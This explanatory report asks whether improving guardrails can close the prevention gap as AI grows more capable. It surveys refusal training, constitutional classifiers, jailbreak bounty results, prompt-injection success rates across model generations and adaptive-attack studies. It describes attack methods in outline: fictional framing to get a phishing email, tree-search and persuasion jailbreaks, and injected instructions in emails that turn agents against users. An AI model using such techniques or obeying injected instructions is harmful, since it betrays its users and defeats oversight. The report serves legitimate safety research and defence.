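# Can better models and guardrails close the gap to safe prevention, or does the gap widen as AI grows more capable?

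## What is the prevention gap, and what is the dispute about?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and its abilities come from training on enormous collections of human writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own computers, and people use them through a chat window or other software. A model that can help a chemistry student can also help someone who wants to make a poison. Developers therefore add guardrails, which are safeguards meant to block harmful requests, outputs or actions. Some guardrails are behaviors trained into the model, and others are separate software around it.

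Guardrails sometimes fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for weaknesses in more than 30 of them since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The stakes have also risen. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The dispute is over whether steady improvement will make such safeguards good enough, or whether something about the problem prevents that.

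### How developers guard a deployed model

Without special measures, a model will try to do what the user asks. According to Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), developers prevent this mainly by training the model to refuse and by filtering its inputs and outputs.

Refusal training happens after the main training. The developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show it declining a bad request. Or people, or another model, score its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that score well. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, reports that OpenAI cut that model's rule-breaking responses by 82% with measures of this sort. The training changes what the model tends to do, but much of the underlying knowledge remains in its weights, the numbers that determine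 its behaviour.

The filters are mostly classifiers, separate automated systems that label a request or an output as allowed or blocked. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Providers also monitor accounts. They can flag a user whose requests repeatedly trigger the filters, then warn that user, reduce their access or ban them. The UK AI Security Institute, in a post discussed below, adds that providers can also reserve the more dangerous functions for vetted customers and quickly repair weaknesses once someone finds them.

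A user might want an email that tricks a bank's customers into giving up their card details. If he asks for this openly, the input classifier will probably block the request, and if it does not, the model will probably refuse.

The user asks again, this time saying the email is for a character in a novel. Rescorla reprints a published series of prompts that use a fictional frame to get a model to write a phishing email. The input classifier now receives a request that looks like those of many honest novelists. Such classifiers commonly produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. A stricter cutoff might catch the user, but it would also block some of the novelists. Each harmless request that a guardrail blocks is a false positive.

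The request then reaches the model, whose refusal training included many plain requests for fraud but perhaps few disguised like this one. Rescorla points out that nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one very close to its training examples. Many models also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so a user who is refused can just try again.

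Suppose the model writes the email. The output classifier receives a polite message about a customer's account, much like those that banks send. A company's security team might request the same text for a staff drill, so this is a dual-use request, one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. If the classifier passes the email, the only remaining safeguard is account monitoring, which detects patterns over time. It may stop the user's next hundred emails, but he already has this one. He can also make the pattern harder to find. Rescorla cites Anthropic's account of AI laboratories that queried its models at scale to copy them, hid the origin of the queries behind proxy networks and mixed in innocuous ones. Their purpose differed from the fraudster's, but they posed much the same monitoring problem.

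Layers help. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three. But attackers mostly work to defeat that independence by looking for a wording that all the layers miss, which they can then reuse.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a whole class of harmful requests. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the security nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method until something works.

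Researchers usually report the outcome of such contests as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that end in the harmful result. The same guardrail can have very different rates depending on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues count success within ten attempts when they chart attacks on successive models, so their figures are not comparable to success rates for single attempts.

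In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Many systems, called agents, now also read web pages and email and use tools on the user's behalf, which allows someone other than the user to attack. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, to turn the model against its user. Rescorla gives the example of an email that, when the user's agent summarises it, causes the agent to send the user's correspondence to a stranger. The user's request is innocent, so an input classifier that checks only what the user typed cannot detect the attack.

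All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter its parameters, and run it without the classifiers or account monitoring. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but further training can undo it.

### What the word "gap" refers to

"Prevention gap" has no settled technical definition, and writers on AI safety use "gap" for several different things. In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute contrasted what models can do with the measures available to manage them, including measures against a loss of human control over AI. FAR.AI's "hundredfold gap" is the difference between the best-guarded and worst-guarded models on the market. This report uses "prevention gap" more narrowly, to mean the difference between how reliably harm must be prevented and how reliably a system's safeguards prevent it.

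Suppose a regulator decides that at most one malicious attempt in a million may end in a certain harm, and tests suggest that one in ten thousand does. The safeguards then stop 99.99% of attempts where safety requires 99.9999%, and failures run at a hundred times the tolerable rate. Now let the developer cut failures tenfold, while a more dangerous model leads the regulator to tighten the limit a hundredfold. The guardrails are better than they were, and failures run at a thousand times the tolerable rate. (In percentage points the gap would have shrunk, so with rates as small as these the ratio is the better guide.)

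Both numbers are meaningful only for a stated kind of use and attacker. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, recommend that rule-makers write requirements in this form, as a tolerated error rate, rather than demand that a system never produce some kind of output. They also insist on counting both the harmful outputs a guardrail misses and the harmless ones it blocks, since a guardrail that blocks everything prevents all harmful outputs but is useless. In practice the required rate is often missing, so people who argue about the size of the gap often lack one of the two numbers needed to measure it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, complains in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk have "limited quantitative benchmarks".

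### Existence, effort and expected harm

A good part of the disagreement comes from measuring the second term, the performance of the safeguards, in different ways. The measure can be whether any bypass exists, how many hours of expert work or how much money a bypass takes, or how much total harm to expect from everyone who attempts one.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. When FAR.AI attacked four leading models in July 2026 with a fixed programme of known techniques, it found universal jailbreaks for two of them for about $58 and $278. For the other two, it spent more than $14,200 and found none. Those two models took more effort to attack, but they may still have universal jailbreaks that this search did not find at that cost.

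Expected harm depends on quantities that no test of a guardrail can measure. Amer and colleagues show that, if no use produces a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that a given use is malicious, σ is the probability that a malicious user gets a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ is the least loss that such an output causes. Better guardrails lower σ, but a more capable model may raise λ, because its forbidden outputs are more useful to attackers and more harmful to their victims.

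The following example shows how the three measures can diverge. The UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold rise in effort between two models released six months apart. The example uses that figure, and its other figures are invented. It assumes that the success rate falls by the same factor as effort rises, that the number of malicious attempts stays the same, and that the earlier model can draft a fraudulent email while the later one can carry out much of a network intrusion.

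| | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a bypass exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Expert time to find one | 10 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Successes per 1,000 malicious attempts | 200 | 5 |
| Loss per success | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| Expected loss per 1,000 malicious attempts | £200,000 | £500,000 |

A bypass still exists and now takes 40 times as much effort, but expected harm is two and a half times higher. If the loss per success had risen only tenfold, expected harm would have fallen to £50,000. Expected harm falls only if σ falls faster than λ rises, and we cannot tell from the Institute's figures whether it does. The fortyfold difference applies to certain categories of malicious request. Over a longer period, the Institute also found that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to about half of them by late 2025. It did not measure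 how many would-be attackers give up when a bypass takes a day's work, or how much damage the rest do.

### Four positions

The hopeful view is that better models and guardrails will narrow the gap far enough for safe prevention. The UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of the December 2025 findings, that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards. FAR.AI said in July 2026 that the flaws it had found were "preventable with engineering that exists today", and the minimum standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) consists of defences that some developers already run. Neither the government nor FAR.AI promises that the gap will close, and FAR.AI says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure. The full claim is therefore an extrapolation from what they report.

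Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, thinks a gap will always remain but that defenders can make it too hard to exploit. In June 2026, he used a proof modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no finite set of guardrails withstands every possible prompt. He proposes that defenders continually look for weaknesses and repair them before attackers find them, until the "cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and that they plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds.

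Others think that the gap widens as models grow more capable. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, posted on 11 March 2025, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the gap "is growing fast", though it was using "gap" in a wider sense and had not yet published its fortyfold result. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited some evidence that getting round safeguards is taking less effort relative to building and maintaining them. If it holds up, this evidence counts against the hopeful view.

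The last position is that better guardrails are the wrong approach. Rescorla, in a draft dated 26 July 2026, grants that guardrails on hosted models are "modestly effective" but considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models. He thinks policy should concentrate on the downstream effects of misuse. For agents, Amer and colleagues favour stopping harmful actions at the system's boundary over judging the text of requests in advance. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, helps clarify the disagreement by dividing misuse into three stages. Guardrails act on the first, in which a malicious person gains access to a capability.

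## How much have guardrails improved, and at what cost to ordinary users?

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) described a way to train them from a written list of rules. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has since published a successor. They covered only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they tried to stop universal jailbreaks while accepting that some single answers would leak.

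Their reason is that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose an attacker gets full answers to 60% of his questions, as the most successful attacker did in the test described below. If the process has ten steps, his chance of getting full answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use this kind of model to argue that partial leaks help a novice far less than a universal jailbreak does. They call the model illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A real attacker might also find the missing answers elsewhere.

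### How a classifier learns from written rules

The developer first writes rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, listing the kinds of content to block and to allow. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories are essential because if all the chemistry in a classifier's training data is forbidden, it will probably block most chemistry.

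A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples from these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks, and the developer adds many ordinary harmless requests. Each text in the training set has a label *y*, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is not.

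Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on this set, both of them language models. The output classifier has the harder job, because users watch an answer appear piece by piece and the system has to stop a harmful one before it is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier produces a number *p*ₜ, its estimate of the probability that the full answer will turn out harmful, given the first *t* tokens. Training pushes every *p*ₜ towards *y* by minimising the sum, over all *t*, of

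−[*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)],

a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. (The full formula has a second term that keeps the classifier's general language ability intact.) In use, the system cuts the answer off as soon as *p*ₜ exceeds a threshold τ. An answer survives only if its highest *p*ₜ stays below τ, so a long harmless answer gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake, and one is enough.

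In the last step, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most test jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as 5% on a public collection of single-turn chats.

### What the attackers managed

Anthropic recruited red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours attacking a prototype guardrail. Each tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten, even at half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

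A second version, built on a smaller model and limited to chemical weapons, was much more usable. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of real conversations and adding 23.7% to computing costs. People usually quote these figures, but the attacks were automated, and the thousands of hours of human testing were spent on the version that refused 44% of traffic. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, it refused about 1.74%.

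In February 2025, Anthropic put a system guarded against chemical-weapons questions online for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the research, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. The safeguards held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic fairly points out that participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker lacks, and that it fixed nothing during the week. Still, the demonstration showed that the safeguards could be bypassed, although finding a way took impressive effort.

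Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system reduced harmful answers by running a sample of the red-teamers' prompts on different set-ups. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. This figure is low probably because the red-teamers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unguarded model often misunderstood them. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%. Almost all of the improvement came from the classifiers, which are software around the model. The input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%.

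Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and compared them at the same false-positive rate. The larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks, and more training data also helped. If this trend continues, developers can use progress in language models to build better guardrails without blocking more harmless users.

### The successor, and what it cost

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocuous material so that the input classifier missed it, or they could get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which never saw the request, didn't recognise the answer as harmful. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32%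 under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It worked better but cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheap classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable in the first classifier because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

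In the final version, the front classifier is a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the more compute-intensive classifier's. The probe and that classifier make less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do.

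The next table gives the results for the four designs. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
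| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Guardrails now clearly require less added computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the earlier system. The gain in robustness is less certain than the fourth column suggests. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if we treat the queries as independent, one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal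 jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The improvement for ordinary users also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. In the table, the older design has a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

### Rare attacks and common mistakes

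When attacks are rare, a classifier that wrongly blocks even a fraction of a percent of harmless requests can block far more of them than attacks. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is an attack.

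In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of blocked requests that are malicious is

π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is tiny, a change in *f* affects far more requests than the same change in *c*. Lowering *f* to 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest system, leaves about 5,000 harmless requests blocked, or about 50 for every attack. Raising *c* from 99% to 99.9% stops, on average, 0.9 more attacks. If this requires a stricter threshold that also raises *f* from 0.5% to 0.6%, the system blocks another 10,000 harmless requests. That might be justified if the attack is a biological weapon, but hardly if it is a phishing email. This helps to explain why developers reserve their strictest classifiers for a few subjects.

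False positives also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. An average over all users doesn't show these differences. In an extreme case, if one request in a thousand were about chemistry and every false positive fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing half of all chemistry questions.

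Refusal training involves the same trade-off. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic says that in its coding tool the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Anthropic has an interest in how its own classifiers look, but the UK AI Security Institute does not sell models, and it produced what is probably the most cited evidence that guardrails are improving. The Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about a fortyfold increase.

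On the earlier system, the UK AI Security Institute's expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, but on the later one the expert had to invent a new attack. This is progress, because someone who could only copy public attacks would not have been able to jailbreak the later system. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert's seven hours. But that time was needed only to discover the attack. If the discoverer publishes the method, the next attacker may again need only minutes, until the developer fixes the weakness.

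Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and these two were tested on one of the most heavily defended subjects. Elsewhere the Institute found much less progress. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model of similar ability.

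The Institute also used data from a public attack competition to check whether more capable models resist attacks better. It found almost no relationship between models' scores on a science test and their robustness (R² = 0.097, so the scores account for about a tenth of the variation). The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. This is compatible with the finding that larger classifiers work better, because a developer still has to build the classifier and pay to run it.

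Later results from the UK AI Security Institute are consistent with this, though it has announced no repeat of the two-system comparison on its blog. In spring 2026 it tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the system, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. The six hours for cybersecurity are not comparable with the seven for biology. Because safeguards on other subjects were easily broken in 2025, the result may mean that serious defences have spread beyond biology, but it is not evidence that the time needed is still rising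 at the earlier pace. In February 2026 the Institute also announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems.

### Prompt injection across successive models

The most striking numbers for agents come from Anthropic's system cards, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a stated number of attempts. Anthropic changed the test over time, so not all rows of this table are comparable.

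| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63.0% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

Gray Swan is a security company. The first row, from late 2025, comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes the attacks as "very strong" and puts rivals' rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* assigns the same three figures to coding environments. The Decoder's label is probably right, because the contents list of what appears to be Anthropic's system card for that model places the Gray Swan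 benchmark under tool use and the coding tests elsewhere. The Opus 4.6 figures come second-hand through SuperAlign and apply to the model without additional safeguards. With those safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. The setting can matter as much as the model, since Opus 4.6 let no attack through in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

The first row (33.6% in ten attempts) and the last (2.0% in fifteen) can't be compared because they come from different benchmarks. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic retired the older benchmark because hardly any of its attacks still worked on Anthropic's models. That is a sign of progress, at least against those attacks. The new benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The safe like-for-like comparison is between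 Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, where the rate fell by nearly two thirds.

Other developers have not kept pace on this test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the system card, which lists attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost no change in one generation. The rate for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from outside Anthropic, was 16.5%. These results call for some caution because Anthropic helped build the benchmark and ran the comparison, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to that alone.

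The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on web-browsing agents in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, that result would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers choose their scenarios, so the true rate could be higher.

### One test, three Claude models

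The numbers so far mostly improve from one version to the next, but those in a 2026 white paper, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), do not. Nicola Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, which has no affiliation with Anthropic. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

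Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from child exploitation and malware to copyright infringement and bad medical advice. An uncensored open-weight model generated the attacks without a human expert. In tree search, it wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and revised them based on the replies. In one-shot persuasion, it reframed the request once, for instance as a professional's question, and received no feedback. He also ran a third, iterative attack and a set of fixed disguises against the two older models.

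Five models from five other companies then judged each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four called the answer harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed harmful completions, all attacks | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |
| Attempts behind them | 66,954 | 66,374 | 15,652 |
| Success rate, tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success rate, one-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
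| Success rate, both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The fair comparison is the row that combines tree search and persuasion, where each model faced the same 15,652 attempts. Robustness improved by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 was less robust than either. The raw counts in the first row are misleading because about 47,000 of the attempts on each older model were fixed disguises, which almost never worked (0.17% against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5). Fable 5.1 faced only tree search and persuasion, so it produced nearly as many harmful completions as Opus 4.8 in less than a quarter of the attempts.

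The change in attack success rates also varied by subject. Under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Across both attacks, cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 1% or less against the two Fable models. Requests for psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any subcategory in the study.

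The judging behind these results has known weaknesses. No person checked the verdicts at scale, and the five judges differed greatly in strictness, with one labeling 20% of the candidate answers harmful and another 66.5%. Fable 5 was the most robust model no matter how many judges' votes Franco required. The order of the other two is less certain, because Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough.

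A bigger problem is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the others, so part of the decline may come from a stronger attack. He argues that a stronger attacker cannot explain the whole decline, because it should not have made child-safety attacks less successful, but he stands by only the direction of the change, not its size. He also tested the models without the filters and monitoring used in finished products, which would lower the rate of successful attacks. His results therefore apply mainly to the models themselves and do not contradict the progress of classifiers built for weapons questions.

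Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts (last row of the table). Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), so most of Fable 5's advantage there came from replying less often. But persuasion succeeded in only 0.7% of answered attempts against Fable 5, compared with 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have made the newer model less evasive but also less robust. Franco sent only harmful requests, so his data cannot show whether Fable 5.1's users got fewer needless refusals.

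## Do the improvements hold against attackers who adapt?

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that fixed disguises worked against Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.17% of attempts. Tree search, which adapts to the model's replies, worked in 8.5%, or fifty times as often. Testing the model only with fixed disguises would therefore greatly understate its vulnerability to attackers who adapt.

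Fixed attacks do badly partly because they are old. A jailbreak becomes well known by working on an earlier model, and developers have usually had a chance to train against it by the time a researcher puts it in a test set. The designers of a new defence may have used the same examples to build it. A low success rate then shows mainly that the defence stops attacks its designers already knew.

A test on a fixed list of attacks also measures the wrong quantity. It estimates the average probability that an attack on the list gets past the defence. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the relevant quantity is the highest probability among the attacks they can find. If 999 of 1,000 attacks on the list always fail and one always works, the test gives an attack success rate of 0.1%, but anyone who finds that one attack succeeds every time.

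The defender must train the model, set the thresholds and release the product before the attacker, who can then study the finished system for as long as they like, has to act. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but the defender must show that no attack can succeed. A developer who hosts the model can change the guardrail later, but usually only after learning of the attack.

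### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had already seen this problem in image-recognition software. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the software misidentify it. Many researchers proposed defences, and others regularly broke them with variants of known attacks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner broke all ten of the methods they examined for spotting altered images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on denying attackers the gradient, the calculation that shows which small changes to an image will do the most damage. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly by approximating the gradient.

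One of the remaining two, adversarial training, held up better. Its designers generated the strongest altered images they could during training and taught the software to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the designers' claims, but those claims were modest because the software still got only 47% of the images right under attack.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences and got round every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had tried. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the designers had overstated what their techniques could do, not that the techniques were worthless.

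The analogy with language models is imperfect. The attackers in these studies could see the inside of the software and had a precise mathematical target. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot has neither advantage, and the automatic methods that worked well on images are slow and unreliable on text. The history is a good reason to distrust weak tests, but does not prove that every guardrail for a language model will fail.

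### Twelve defences, attacked again

Many designers of guardrails for language models nevertheless went back to testing against fixed lists of attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, checked how reliable those tests were. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and most against prompt injection, using whatever method they thought most likely to work against each.

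Three of the defences add something to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that try to detect an attack. The last two rely on a secret, such as a hidden test instruction that the model won't carry out if it is following instructions in the untrusted text instead.

The attacks also came in four families, which share a process of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping what looks promising and revising it. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help. In reinforcement learning, a language model practises writing attacks and is rewarded for progress. In search, a language model rewrites the best attempts so far, over many rounds. In the fourth family, people write and revise the attacks.

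These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. The originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test.

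Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences against a fixed attack and the search attack on the same benchmark, in which an agent does office, chat and travel tasks. The search attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, for two of the four models they used.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
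| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
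| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so that test could not show whether a defence worked. The search attack was a better test because it succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, lowered this to 47%, which is probably more than noise, but it made almost no difference with Gemini. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues think an attack with a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios, but they did not test this.

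They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and report that participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants because, as a group, they had many more chances. The best single participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

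Most individual submissions failed, however. When MELON guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. By success per submission the defence was nearly thirty times better than nothing, and someone still beat it. (The detailed results list 0.0% for three guarded set-ups, which is hard to square with a clean sweep. The explanation may be that this count also required the agent to finish the user's own task.)

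One deliberate limit of the study is that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Even so, the search attack did not need many queries where it succeeded. The median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Another limit is that the attacker received information an outsider might lack, such as a filter's confidence score.

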